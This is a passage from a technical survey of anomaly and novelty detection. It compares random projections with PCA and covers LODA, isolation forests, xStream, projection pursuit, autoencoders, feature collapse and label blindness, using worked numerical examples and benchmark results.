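The paper also rightly warns that random projection may not help, and may even harm, isolation forests and histogram methods. An isolation forest repeatedly picks a feature and splits the data at a random value, and it treats a point as anomalous if a few splits are enough to separate it from the rest. The histogram-based outlier score builds a histogram for each feature and adds up how rare the point's values are. In *SUOD*, an earlier version of the work, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2020) attribute the risk to these methods' reliance on splitting subspaces.

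A random projection can hide an anomaly from a detector that examines each coordinate separately. Suppose normal data have 100 independent features with a standard deviation of one, and an anomaly is 10 standard deviations out on a single feature. A histogram of that feature reveals the anomaly. After a random projection to 20 dimensions, the shift is spread over all 20 coordinates. It is about one standard deviation on each, and typically about two on the most affected, so no single histogram shows anything odd. The squared Mahalanobis distance, which combines all the coordinates, still rises by about 20, while its standard deviation on normal data is 6.3.

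### Random projection compared with PCA

If a projection $P$ from $d$ to $k$ dimensions has perpendicular rows of unit length, the share of squared displacement it keeps along axis $j$ is the $j$-th diagonal entry of $P^\top P$, and these shares always add up to $k$. PCA gives a share of 1 to each of the $k$ leading components and 0 to the rest. A random projection gives every component a share of about $k/d$, so it weakens every signal, but it is not designed to discard any particular direction.

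When the covariance is known and the data are white, a shift that adds $\delta^2$ to the squared distance in all $d$ dimensions adds $\delta^2 k/d$ on average after projection to $k$ dimensions. The standard deviation of the squared distance among normal points falls from $\sqrt{2d}$ to $\sqrt{2k}$. The separation is therefore multiplied by $\sqrt{k/d}$, which is 0.45 for a projection from 100 dimensions to 20. Ding and Kolaczyk's formula gives much the same loss.

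PCA can instead increase the separation. The milder anomaly from the first section is a shift of 4 standard deviations along one large axis. PCA raises its separation from 1.1 to 5.1 standard deviations of the score, whereas a random projection of the whitened data to 20 dimensions lowers it to 0.5.

For the same $k$, the choice depends on where the anomaly lies. With $S$ and $s$ again as its squared standardized shifts on the leading and the remaining components, PCA gives the greater average separation when

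$$\frac{S}{S+s} > \frac{k}{d}.$$

With five dimensions out of 100, PCA does better than a random projection if the leading components hold more than 5% of the anomaly's squared standardized shift. Many faults meet this condition easily, which favors PCA. But when PCA fails, it loses the anomaly completely, and it loses the same anomalies every time. An analyst who has no idea how anomalies will differ from normal data may prefer a random projection, which loses a moderate amount of the signal from every anomaly.

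Freksen mentions using a random projection to remove most of the dimensions with little computation, then PCA to reduce the remainder more carefully. For novelty detection, this brings back PCA's tendency to discard novelty in low-variance directions. In the running example, a random projection to 20 dimensions keeps a trace of A, but the five leading components of the projected data still hold more than 99% of the variance. The 95% rule would therefore discard nearly all of that trace unless the detector also scored the residual.

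## Ensembles of random projections

A single random projection weakens every anomaly. An analyst can instead draw many projections, fit a separate detector to each and combine the scores. SUOD did this with projections that kept most of the dimensions. The lightweight on-line detector of anomalies (LODA) uses projections onto a single dimension. In one dimension, a plain histogram estimates density well and needs only a few hundred examples.

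### LODA

Pevný (2016), in *Loda*, introduced the method and tested it on 36 datasets. Dietterich and Zemicheal (2018), in *Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Missing Values*, describe it in three steps:

1. Start with a vector of $d$ zeros, pick $\sqrt d$ positions at random and fill them with draws from a standard normal distribution. Call the result $w_t$.
2. Compute $w_t^\top x$ for every training example and build a histogram $\hat p_t$ of these values.
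3. Repeat until there are $T$ histograms, then score a point by its average negative log density:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log \hat p_t(w_t^\top x).$$

Dietterich and Zemicheal used $T = 100$. Training takes little time or memory, and LODA can update its histograms as new data arrive. The zeros in $w_t$ help when a sensor fails. With 100 features, each projection uses only 10, so the detector can average over the roughly 90 of 100 histograms that don't need the missing reading.

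### What 100 projections leave out

According to the Cramér–Wold theorem, the distributions of all one-dimensional projections together determine the distribution of the original data. This holds because the characteristic function of a random vector $X$ at the point $sw$, $E\,e^{i s\, w^\top X}$, is also the characteristic function of the projection $w^\top X$ at $s$. If the projections of two random vectors have the same distribution in every direction $w$, the vectors therefore have the same characteristic function everywhere, and hence the same distribution.

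The theorem applies only when every direction is used. If the data have 10,000 dimensions, 100 projections discard at least 9,900. LODA's sparse vectors also omit some features entirely, and LODA cannot detect a fault confined to one of them. Each vector uses 100 of the 10,000 features, so a given feature has a $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, chance of appearing in none of the 100 vectors.

A detector that scores each projection separately can miss an anomaly even if it uses every possible projection. In the earlier example of a ring of normal points with an anomaly at its empty centre, the anomaly projects to the middle of the normal data in every direction, so it looks normal each time. The full set of projections contains the information that the centre is empty, but recovering it requires combining the projections themselves, as a medical scanner combines X-rays from many angles, rather than taking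 the average or maximum of their separate scores.

### The score of A under averaging

In the running example, 100 random directions almost surely span all 100 dimensions, so the ensemble discards none, but the detector can still miss A. Along a dense random direction, one with all 100 weights non-zero, the five large axes give normal points a standard deviation of about 22. A moves by about 2, or 0.09 standard deviations. Fewer than one dense direction in ten million would place A more than 3.9 standard deviations from the mean.

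Sparse directions do much better. A vector with 10 non-zero entries has a 10% chance of including A's axis, and in 61% of those cases it includes none of the five large axes. About 6% of projections therefore include A's axis and no large ones, and in these A lies an average of 5 standard deviations from the centre. In the 90% that omit A's axis, A lies exactly at the centre, and in the remaining 4% a large axis usually hides its displacement.

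Whether six good projections in a hundred are enough depends on how much each can add to the average, which depends on how the histogram treats empty bins. Suppose there are 1,000 normal examples and the bins are half a standard deviation wide. The central bin then holds about 197 examples. An empty bin has a log density of minus infinity, so the detector needs a floor, such as counting an empty bin as if it held one example. With that floor, a point in an empty bin scores $\ln 197 = 5.3$ more than a point in the central bin.

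Measure all scores from the central bin. Even if all six good projections put A in an empty bin, its average score is

$$\frac{6 \times 5.3 + 94 \times 0}{100} = 0.32.$$

Normal points score about 0.5 on average because they are seldom at the centre of every projection, so roughly nine in ten score higher than A. The threshold for 1% false alarms is about 1. About ten projections include B's axis and put B in an empty bin, which gives it a score of 0.53. This is only a little higher than A's score and close to the normal average, even though B is 200 units from the mean.

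Both anomalies have lower scores because they are at the mean on every other axis. If a faulty process instead shifts every normal point by 2 along A's axis, the other 94 projections contribute their usual 0.5 and the score rises to about 0.8, which is higher than the scores of most unshifted points but still below the threshold.

Averaging cancels these alarms because the floor limits each one to 5.3. If the detector fitted a Gaussian to each projection instead of a histogram, A would average 1.2 and B about 17, but the detector would lose the histogram's ability to follow data of any shape. A much lower floor, such as a probability of $10^{-12}$ for an empty bin, would raise A's score to as much as 1.6. It would also raise the scores of new normal points that fall just outside the range of the training data, which would raise the threshold too.

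An ensemble can also weight its projections unequally. *GLAD* (2018) points out that randomly chosen projections will not all isolate anomalies well in every part of the data space. It uses an analyst's feedback to learn which projections matter in each region, but this requires some labelled anomalies.

### The price of a maximum

A detector that takes the highest score over all projections would keep the alarms that averaging cancels, but it would also keep every false alarm. If each of 100 projections independently flags 1% of normal points, 63% of normal points trigger at least one alarm.

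To keep the total flagged at 1%, each projection can flag only about 0.01%, which requires a threshold of 3.9 standard deviations for Gaussian data. A still exceeds that threshold on at least one projection in about 97% of random draws of 100 sparse vectors, and B does in practically all of them. For anomalies this extreme, taking the maximum across projections works far better than taking the average.

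Such a rare tail is hard to estimate. Of 1,000 training examples, on average only 0.1 lie beyond 3.9 standard deviations on a given projection, so a histogram can't locate the threshold. The analyst could instead raise an alarm whenever a point falls outside the training range on any projection. A new normal point falls outside the range on a given projection with probability 2/1,001, so the chance of a false alarm across 100 independent projections is 18%. Keeping that chance below 1% would take about 20,000 examples.

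Averaging scores across projections suits anomalies that are slightly odd in many of them, because the small deviations add up while the noise partly cancels. Taking the maximum score suits anomalies that are extreme in a few projections.

### Rotated data

Sparse vectors help with A only because its displacement lies along a single feature. Suppose the same data are randomly rotated, so that every feature mixes all the principal components. Distances, eigenvalues and Mahalanobis distances don't change, but a vector with 10 non-zero entries now combines 10 random directions in the original space, which gives a dense random direction. A is again displaced by 0.09 standard deviations in a typical projection, and taking the maximum can't reveal it either.

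Real features are not randomly rotated, and a fault often affects a few sensors directly, which is a reason to expect sparse vectors to outperform dense ones on raw measurements. There is less reason to expect this for the internal features of a neural network or for data released only as principal components.

### Isolation forests and feature subsets

An isolation forest relies on the original features even more than LODA does. Dietterich and Zemicheal describe the usual version as 100 trees, each of which isolates 256 training examples from one another by random cuts on single features. Each cut is therefore a projection onto one axis, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem* (Emmott, Das and colleagues, 2015) groups isolation forests with LODA as projection-based methods.

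The cuts depend on where a point falls within a feature's range, not on the feature's units, so A and B are equally hard to isolate. A typical path has about ten cuts, each with a 1% chance of using the feature on which A is abnormal, so only about one tree in ten tests that feature. In the other trees, A is in the middle of every feature tested, where points take longest to isolate, so the anomaly barely shortens A's average path length.

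Unlike one-dimensional histograms, a tree can detect unusual combinations, because each cut applies only to the points that earlier cuts have left together. In the earlier example of two thermometers that normally agree, one cut can select the points where the first reads high, and the next can separate those where the second reads low. With hundreds of features, though, a path of ten cuts rarely includes both relevant features.

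Feature bagging draws random subsets of the features, runs a detector on each and averages the scores. This can still flag A if the detector's score has no upper limit. Suppose each subset has 10 features and the detector uses the Mahalanobis distance. One subset in ten contains A's feature, and A's squared distance in those subsets is 400, so its average over all subsets is 40. Normal points average 10, with a standard deviation of about 1.5. After a random rotation, A's average falls to 21, barely above the 1% threshold of about 20.

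### xStream

*xStream* (Manzoor, Lamba and Akoglu, 2018) combines random projections with a density estimate that uses several projections at once. It is designed for data streams in which new features can appear at any time. The method first computes $K$ projections whose weights are zero with probability 2/3 and otherwise $+\sqrt{3/K}$ or $-\sqrt{3/K}$ with equal probability. These sparse projections still roughly preserve distances, in the sense of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. A hash of each feature's name determines its weight in each projection, so a new feature has weights as soon as it appears.

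The density estimate comes from structures called half-space chains. At each level, a chain picks one of the $K$ projected coordinates at random and divides it into bins about half as wide as its range. If the chain picks the same coordinate again, it halves the bin width. Each new division subdivides the cells from the levels above, and the chain counts the training points in every cell. With $H_l(x)$ for the count in the cell that contains $x$ at level $l$, the score over $M$ chains is

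$$S(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{\text{chains}}\; \min_{l}\; 2^l H_l(x).$$

A low score means an anomaly. The factor $2^l$ compensates for the smaller cells at deeper levels. The formula takes the score from the most anomalous level in each chain and averages these scores across chains, which combines both rules from the LODA discussion.

In the running example, about 4% of xStream's projections include A's axis but none of the large ones, and A lies about 3.5 standard deviations out in these projections. With the paper's settings of 100 projections and 15 levels, about half the chains use at least one of them, and the rest don't help detect A.

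Manzoor and colleagues compared xStream with LODA, isolation forests and two other ensembles on eight standard datasets, using average precision, which measures how well a detector puts anomalies at the top of its ranking. xStream had the best average rank of the five methods, 1.75, but the differences between the methods were not statistically significant ($p = 0.11$).

They then added columns of pure noise to the four datasets with the fewest features. Adding 1,500 noise columns to a cancer dataset with 30 features lowered average precision from 0.85 to 0.80 for xStream, from 0.83 to 0.34 for LODA and from 0.62 to 0.12 for the isolation forest. Across 16 such tests, xStream ranked significantly above every method except LODA.

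The noise had only a tenth of the standard deviation of the original features, which favours projections. A projection adds up values in their own units, so weak noise has a weak effect, whereas an isolation forest makes 98% of its cuts on the noise columns. Methods therefore do better on this test if they give little weight to low-variance features, like the one that separates A from normal points in the running example.

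### Results on 47 datasets

The two most recent large comparisons are less favourable to LODA. Both use ADBench, a collection of 47 tabular datasets with 3 to 1,555 features. *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection* (Bershtman and Cohen, 2026) tests every detector on held-out points, once after training on normal examples only and once after training on data that includes anomalies. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (Diop, 2026), a preprint, scores the same points that the detectors were fitted to. The table gives the mean AUROC.

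| Detector | Normal training data, new points | Mixed training data, new points | Mixed data, same points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 85.1% | 73.9% | 72.9% |
| LOF | 82.9% | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| Isolation forest | 79.6% | 76.4% | 76.2% |
| Histogram per feature | 77.4% | 74.4% | 74.3% |
| PCA | 76.7% | 72.5% | 74.1% |
| LODA | 69.8% | 66.0% | 65.5% |

The first two columns come from Bershtman and Cohen. The last comes from Diop, who skipped the slower detectors on the largest datasets, so it doesn't always cover all 47.

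In the first column, the one that matters for novelty detection, LODA is 15 points behind a plain nearest-neighbour distance, 10 behind the isolation forest, and almost 8 behind histograms of individual features. These histograms differ from LODA mainly in not mixing features at random. Many anomalies in these datasets probably stand out on individual features and become harder to detect when other features are mixed in.

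In 2018, Dietterich and Zemicheal had counted LODA among the most effective detectors, citing earlier benchmarks. Some of the change may be due to the implementation. Both 2026 comparisons ran LODA through the Python library PyOD, where the number of histogram bins is a setting (Zhao, *Source code for pyod.models.loda*), whereas the original method chooses it from the data. Neither comparison includes xStream.

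Bershtman and Cohen's own detectors, a leading method, use random feature subsets. They measure nearest-neighbour distances in the internal features of TabPFN, a network pretrained on synthetic tables, which they run on several random halves of the columns as well as on the full table. Adding the halves raised the AUROC by 1.9 points with mixed training data. The best version reached 85.9% after training on normal data. This was less than a point above nearest neighbours on the raw features, and nearest neighbours had the better average rank.

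Diop's detector, WAND, combines random directions with the original axes because, as he notes, purely random directions systematically miss anomalies confined to one feature. Adding the axes raised the mean AUROC from 74.5% to 75.2% in a test of the separate components. The opposite weakness showed up on synthetic data in which the anomalies broke a correlation among three or six features while each feature stayed near its normal range. A detector that examines every feature separately scored 53%, about chance, and WAND scored 91%. (Diop also describes drawing the directions after whitening, which may explain how random directions could pick up such a displacement.)

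### Searching for the revealing direction

Instead of hoping that a random direction will reveal an anomaly, a detector can search for one. Statisticians call this projection pursuit. Its best-known score for outliers is the Stahel–Donoho outlyingness, which Dağıdır, Hubert and Rousseeuw (2025), in *Kernel Outlier Detection*, define as

$$O(x) = \sup_{\lVert v\rVert = 1} \frac{\lvert v^\top x - \operatorname{med}_j(v^\top x_j)\rvert}{\operatorname{MAD}_j(v^\top x_j)}.$$

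Here med is the median of the projected data, and MAD is the median distance from that median, multiplied by 1.483 so that it equals the standard deviation for Gaussian data. Because both are based on medians, a minority of anomalies can't distort them much. A point counts as outlying if it stands out in at least one direction.

For Gaussian data with plenty of examples, the search has a familiar answer. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

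$$\sup_v \frac{(v^\top u)^2}{v^\top \Sigma v} = u^\top \Sigma^{-1} u,$$

so the highest outlyingness over all directions is the Mahalanobis distance. A and B both score 20, and a rotation of the data makes no difference. The search also inherits the Mahalanobis distance's need for data. With fewer examples than dimensions, almost every new point has infinite outlyingness because of the directions that never varied in training.

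No detector can try every direction, as *A Measure of Directional Outlyingness with Applications to Image Data and Video* (2016) notes, so the choice of directions matters. The oldest method draws $d$ data points at random and takes the direction perpendicular to the hyperplane through them. These directions adapt to the shape of the data. In whitened coordinates they are uniformly random, so A lies about 2 standard deviations out along a typical direction instead of 0.09. With 1,000 directions, the highest value for A is nearly 7, while a normal point's is about 3.4. The detector therefore detects A even on rotated data, without computing the covariance matrix. It still needs many more examples than dimensions.

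Candidates that take less computation lose this advantage. A common choice is the line through two random data points, but two normal points differ mostly along the large axes, so these lines miss A. Uniformly random directions perform poorly and get worse as the dimension grows, according to earlier work that Dağıdır and colleagues cite.

They also found that the denominator could become extremely small in some directions, which inflated the score, so their method never lets it fall below a fifth of the median MAD over random directions. On the raw data of the running example, this floor would be about 0.42, four times the true standard deviation along A's axis. A's outlyingness would drop from 20 to 4.8, against about 4.4 for a typical normal point. Dağıdır and colleagues apply the floor after a kernel transformation, where the variances differ from these. The floor protects against false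 alarms in directions with almost no variance, but it also makes A harder to detect, because A stands out in those same directions.

The search also can't exclude a hole in the middle of the data. A point is accepted if its projection onto each direction falls within that direction's interval, so the accepted region is convex. Dağıdır and colleagues illustrate this with 800 normal points around a circle, 100 outliers inside it and 100 outside. The outliers inside the circle had much lower outlyingness than the normal points. Applying a Gaussian kernel transformation before the search separated the three groups.

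### Outliers in the sample and novelty still to come

Valla, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2023), in *Abnormal component analysis*, use the direction search to reduce dimension. Unlike PCA, abnormal component analysis looks for directions in which single points stand out most:

1. For every point in the dataset, search for the direction in which it is most outlying.
2. Take the direction belonging to the most outlying point of all as the first component.
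3. Repeat the search among directions perpendicular to the components found so far.

In their illustration, 100 points in three dimensions include two groups of five anomalies. The first component separates one group and the second separates the other. The weights in each component indicate which measurements made the points abnormal. The number of operations is proportional to $p\,k\,d\,n^2$ for $p$ components, $k$ candidate directions per search, $d$ dimensions and $n$ points. With 10,000 points, 100 dimensions and 1,000 candidates, computing one component takes on the order of $10^{13}$ operations.

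This is a good way to examine outliers already in a dataset. If the sample included a few copies of A, a thorough search could find their axis, which PCA would discard. If the sample contains only normal examples, the search finds the direction in which the most extreme normal point lies farthest from the rest, and there is no particular reason to expect a future fault to lie in that direction. Keeping only those components would therefore make A undetectable, as PCA does.

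Other methods depend similarly on the sample. *Robust and efficient estimation of high dimensional scatter and location* (2015) describes a search that adds random directions to $2d$ directions of extreme kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. A few outliers can produce heavy tails along their own direction, but only if they are already in the sample. WAND weights each direction by the most extreme point along it in the data used for fitting. When A is absent from those data, the directions that would reveal it get little or no weight.

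When the kind of novelty is unknown in advance, the detector has to wait until a new point arrives before searching for directions. Dağıdır and colleagues point out that outlyingness is defined for any point, including one outside the sample. The detector can therefore keep a large set of candidate directions or run a new search for each point it scores. Either way, it needs the new point's original measurements, not a compressed description of them.

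The search also raises the scores of normal points, since each of them stands out in some direction. With 110 examples, as in the running example, a new normal point typically lies about 37 standard deviations from the mean along its best direction, measured by the estimated covariance. The held-out examples used to set the threshold therefore have to go through the same search.

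## Neural encoders as the reduction step

For photographs, sound and text, a neural network usually does the reduction. The network turns each input $x$ into a feature vector $z = e(x)$, and the detector fits a density to the feature vectors of normal examples. This is density estimation after dimensionality reduction, even without PCA. When Rippel and colleagues or Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier applied PCA to network features, they were reducing the data a second time.

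Neural encoders help because distances between raw pixels poorly reflect what images show. Ruff and colleagues distinguish low-level sensory anomalies, such as a cut in a carpet, from semantic anomalies, such as a dog among cats. In raw pixels, a cat can be closer to a dog with similar fur than to other cats. Features that separate dogs from cats have to ignore fur colour, lighting and pose, so an anomaly that differs from normal images only in those respects may go undetected.

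### Curved sets of identical inputs

A linear projection discards the same directions everywhere. With an encoder, the inputs that share a feature vector $z$ form a set

$$\{x : e(x) = z\},$$

which may be curved. This set takes the place of the discarded directions. Let $J(x)$ be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the measurements. To first order, the features don't respond to a small change $v$ if $J(x)v = 0$, and the changes that satisfy this equation differ from one input to another.

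An encoder that maps each point in the plane to its distance from the origin gives the same code to all points on a circle centred there. The direction it ignores varies from point to point: a small vertical move barely changes the code at (1, 0), and a small horizontal move barely changes it at (0, 1). This encoder solves the earlier problem of an anomaly at the centre of a ring, because points on a ring of radius 1 around the origin have code 1 and the centre has code 0. But if the normal points occupy only the upper half of the ring, an anomaly on the lower half gets the same code as they do.

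Every continuous encoder with fewer output dimensions than input dimensions loses some differences between inputs. By invariance of domain, a theorem of topology, every neighbourhood in the input space, however small, contains different inputs with the same features. Training determines which inputs these are.

### Autoencoders

An autoencoder pairs the encoder with a decoder $g$ that rebuilds the input, usually imperfectly, from its code. Training adjusts both networks to minimize the average of $\lVert x - g(e(x))\rVert^2$ over the normal examples. The code has fewer numbers than the input, so the encoder has to keep whatever helps most in rebuilding normal examples. Analysts can score a new point by the density of its code, its reconstruction error, or both. These two scores are the nonlinear counterparts of $T^2$ and $Q$.

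The correspondence is exact for linear networks. In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes start from the known result that a fully trained linear autoencoder uses the leading principal components, possibly mixed by an invertible matrix $C$. The code of a centred point $u$ is then $CPu$. The decoder multiplies this by $P^\top C^{-1}$, so $C$ cancels and the output is $P^\top P u$, the PCA reconstruction. A linear autoencoder therefore has the same weaknesses as PCA. A density on its codes misses A, and its reconstruction error misses B, however far B lies from the normal data.

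For nonlinear networks, they prove the same failure only in a very simple case with ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Suppose the normal points lie on the diagonal between (0, 0) and (1, 1). An encoder that adds the two coordinates and a decoder that gives half the sum to each will rebuild (1000, 1000) as perfectly as the normal points.

For larger ReLU networks, the argument is informal. Far enough out in a given direction, no unit switches on or off, so the network behaves like a linear one. Bouman and Heskes trained small autoencoders with a one-number code on points in the plane. They found near-perfect reconstruction well outside the data, with smaller errors than in much of the area the normal points occupied. Sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs, largely prevented this, but with two clusters of normal points they left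 a strip of low error between the clusters.

The same authors then trained a convolutional autoencoder with a two-number code on handwritten digits. They decoded a grid of codes into artificial images, ran each image back through the autoencoder and looked for small reconstruction errors. With 4, 5 and 7 as the normal digits, one image that resembled none of them had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error for a real training digit was 8.47. With 0 and 1 as the normal digits, a blend of the two had an error of 0.022, while the lowest error for a real training digit was 1.61. The detector would rank both artificial images as more normal than every real digit in the training data.

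The narrow bottleneck probably accounts for some of this gap. Real digits vary in many more than two ways, so they always differ somewhat from the images the decoder can produce. An artificial image comes from the decoder, and its error is nearly zero if the encoder maps it back to its original code. The test was also designed to find failures, so it doesn't measure how often real anomalies would cause them.

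The failures depended on the choice of digits and on the random starting weights. Some regions of low error disappeared after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. One region contained slanted 1s, which a user would want the detector to accept. Bouman and Heskes conclude that an autoencoder can seem to work well even though its user cannot tell from normal data whether it will fail later.

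### Scoring the code and the error together

Several detectors also score the code, as Bouman and Heskes describe. Zong and colleagues (2018) fitted a mixture of Gaussians in the code space, Denouden and colleagues (2018) used the Mahalanobis distance in that space, and Cheng and colleagues (2021) used the distance from the centre of the codes.

Suppose a detector accepts $x$ only if its code lies in a region $\mathcal A$ and its reconstruction error is at most $r^2$. Then every accepted input satisfies

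$$\lVert x - g(z)\rVert \le r \quad\text{for some } z \in \mathcal A.$$

Every accepted input therefore lies within $r$ of the decoder's output for some accepted code. If the set $\mathcal A$ of accepted codes is closed and bounded and the decoder is continuous, the accepted inputs are bounded too. Using both scores therefore rejects the very distant points that either score alone can miss, as using $T^2$ and $Q$ together does.

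The detector can still accept a code that decodes to something abnormal. For example, the code for the blend of 0 and 1 lies where the two digits' codes meet, so it has normal codes nearby. Distance from the centre is an especially poor novelty score here, because the centre of two clusters lies between them. A mixture with one Gaussian per digit does better, but only if there is a gap between the digits' codes.

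Small defects can also go undetected, because $r$ has to be large enough to admit normal examples. Pixel values in the digit test run from 0 to 1, so an error of 8.47 must be a sum over the pixels, not an average. Turning eight black pixels white adds 8 to that sum. An image produced by the decoder could therefore contain an eight-pixel defect and still have a lower error than any normal 4, 5 or 7, as long as the defect didn't change the image's code.

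### What a training task discards

Many detectors use an encoder trained for another purpose, such as classification. Suppose a network learns to sort screws by length. It needs only length, so a rusty screw and a clean one of the same length may get identical features. Storing information about rust would not improve the sorting, and the usual penalties on large weights discourage it. A classifier also has no decoder, so there is no reconstruction error to reveal the rust. The feature residuals used by SubspaceAD and the kernel PCA detectors measure only what PCA removes from the features, not information the network has already discarded.

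Self-supervised training constructs a task from unlabelled data. SimCLR, a common method for images, makes two altered copies of each image and trains the network to give those copies similar features and to give copies of different images dissimilar features. If the alterations change colour and orientation, training penalizes features that respond to either. An anomaly that differs from normal images only in colour is then hard to detect.

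Feature collapse means that distinct inputs receive nearly the same features. Van Amersfoort and co-authors used the term in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020). Feature collapse differs from the neural collapse described earlier, in which training examples contract towards their class means, but both can occur in the same network.

A year later, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, traced a severe form of collapse to the training objective. In deep kernel learning, a network's features feed a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples. That uncertainty can serve as a novelty score. The training objective includes the penalty

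$$\log\,\lvert K + \sigma^2 I\rvert,$$

where $K$ holds the similarities between the features of the training examples and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. For two examples with similarity $\rho$ and a noise variance of 0.01, the determinant is $1.01^2 - \rho^2$. If the examples go from unrelated features to identical ones, the penalty falls from 0.02 to −3.9. Training therefore favours merging examples as long as the predictions still fit.

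The penalty depends only on training examples, so it doesn't determine where novel inputs end up. In the paper's illustration, where the two training classes are clusters of points, an unconstrained network squeezed the whole plane onto a line, and a point unrelated to either cluster landed on top of one of them.

### Limiting how far distances shrink

The usual remedy is to require, for all inputs $x$ and $y$,

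$$K_L \lVert x-y\rVert \;\le\; \lVert e(x)-e(y)\rVert \;\le\; K_U \lVert x-y\rVert.$$

A map with this property is called bi-Lipschitz. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), which covers density estimates on network features, calls the two bounds sensitivity and smoothness. A positive $K_L$ would rule out collapse because it would keep distant inputs far apart.

The 2020 paper used a gradient penalty, which pushes the gradient of the summed similarities to the class centres towards length 1 at each training input. A network can satisfy this requirement even if the sum is insensitive to every direction perpendicular to the gradient, so the penalty encourages sensitivity without guaranteeing a lower bound on it.

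The 2021 paper relied on residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. If a layer computes $x + h(x)$ and $h$ stretches distances by a factor of at most $c$, then

$$\lVert x + h(x) - y - h(y)\rVert \;\ge\; \lVert x-y\rVert - \lVert h(x)-h(y)\rVert \;\ge\; (1-c)\lVert x-y\rVert.$$

This is a useful lower bound when $c$ is below 1. Spectral normalization controls $c$ by limiting how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector. However, the main experiment used a limit of 3 to avoid hurting accuracy, so the inequality guarantees nothing there. The network also reduced 3,072 pixel values to 640 features, and no continuous map between those dimensions can have a positive $K_L$ for all inputs. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that their downsampling steps are not bi-Lipschitz and that the method offers no guarantee.

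The measured improvement was nevertheless large, though a change of network could explain much of it. With CIFAR-10 as normal data and house numbers as novel data, one deep kernel method had an AUROC of 49.8% without the constraints and 95.9% with them. Another rose from 87.6% to 95.8%. The unconstrained versions used VGG-19, while the constrained ones used a wide residual network. An ordinary classifier with a wide residual network reached 93.2%.

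Recent papers still use such constraints. *Distance-informed Neural Processes* (2025) adds a training penalty that encourages both bounds, and *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) builds on Lipschitz-regularized deep kernels.

Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Lipschitz Autoencoder With Injectivity Guarantee*, set a more attainable goal. They require different codes only for different points on the data manifold, the curved lower-dimensional surface on which the normal data are assumed to lie. They penalize pairs of training examples that are far apart along this surface but have codes too close together. This addresses a failure they show with 20 points arranged in a V, where ordinary autoencoders gave overlapping codes to points on different arms.

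They also bound the singular values of the encoder's Jacobian, which limits how much the encoder can stretch or shrink small movements along the surface. For novelty detection, this helps keep apart codes that would otherwise overlap. The bounds don't cover anomalies off the surface, so detecting those still depends on the reconstruction error.

### Label blindness

*Can We Ignore Labels In Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, ICLR 2025) gives conditions under which unlabelled training is certain to fail. Suppose an input consists of two independent parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The training task $y_1$ depends only on $x_1$, while $x_2$ determines whether the input is novel. For faces, $x_1$ might be identity and $x_2$ expression.

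The theorem concerns features $z$ that contain everything the task needs and minimize

$$I(x;z) - \beta\, I(z;y_1).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable provides about another, and $\beta$ weights information about the task. The second term is the same for all features that are sufficient for the task, so the best of these have the smallest first term. Information about $x_2$ would add bits to the first term without improving the second, so the best features contain none, and $I(x_2;z) = 0$. Choosing the normal examples by their expression doesn't help, because it leaves the distribution of $x_1$ unchanged.

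A little information about $x_2$ wouldn't help much. Identifying one of seven equally common expressions takes 2.8 bits. If the features contained only 0.1 bits about the expression, Fano's inequality implies that any classifier using them would be wrong at least 71% of the time, compared with 86% for guessing.

Like Tembine's theorem about PCA, this result assumes exact independence. It also assumes that training discards all unnecessary information, but ordinary training doesn't explicitly minimize the expression above. Yang, Kar and colleagues concede in *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) that large networks may not compress that far.

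To test for label blindness, Yang, Yu and Desell randomly held out a quarter of the classes in each dataset as novel and treated the rest as normal. They call this adjacent out-of-distribution detection. The datasets covered seven facial expressions, 196 car models and 101 kinds of food. The table gives AUROC averaged over three random splits.

| Detector | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
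| Confidence of a classifier trained on labels | 70.8% | 69.2% | 78.8% |
| SimCLR features, nearest neighbours | 52.0% | 52.5% | 61.1% |
| SimCLR features, Mahalanobis distance | 55.0% | 52.7% | 64.4% |
| Rotation features, nearest neighbours | 46.1% | 51.1% | 49.7% |
| Diffusion model, filling in masked parts | 54.7% | 53.8% | 52.9% |
| CLIPN, range over three scoring rules | 44–59% | 65–81% | 71–85% |

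The rotation features come from a network trained to predict how far an image had been rotated. CLIPN was pretrained on captioned photographs and compares an image with the names of the normal classes, without training on their images.

On faces and cars, the SimCLR, rotation and diffusion detectors performed close to chance. Yet SimCLR features with nearest neighbours reached 98.1% to 99.8% when the novel images came from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Testing only on such distant images would have hidden the weakness. Labels helped, but even the supervised classifier accepted 81% to 89% of the novel images when set to accept 95% of normal ones.

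These results fit the theorem, but they don't prove that the features lacked the necessary information. The diffusion detector compares images with their reconstructions instead of scoring a short feature vector, and it did no better. A held-out car model may look so much like the others that it falls in a region where normal cars are common. A density-based detector would then accept it even without compression.

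### Networks trained in one domain

Training on labels can cause the opposite loss. If every training image is an X-ray, recognizing X-rays doesn't help to diagnose disease. Yang, Kar and colleagues use the same information argument to prove that fully compressed features would retain nothing about the domain (the kind of image) if the domain features are independent of those that determine the class.

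In one reported result, a model trained on medical images accepted 53% of handwritten digits at the threshold that accepts 95% of normal images. This is a very bad result for such an easy distinction. But features with no relevant information would have let through about 95% of the digits, so the model's features kept some of the information needed to tell them apart.

### What broad pretraining preserves

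A network pretrained on millions of varied images may have features for scratches, textures and shapes that it would not have learned from images of perfect screws alone. SubspaceAD relied on such features to detect defects given only one normal photograph. Pretraining can therefore make up for much of what normal data lack, if it covered the distinctions that later matter.

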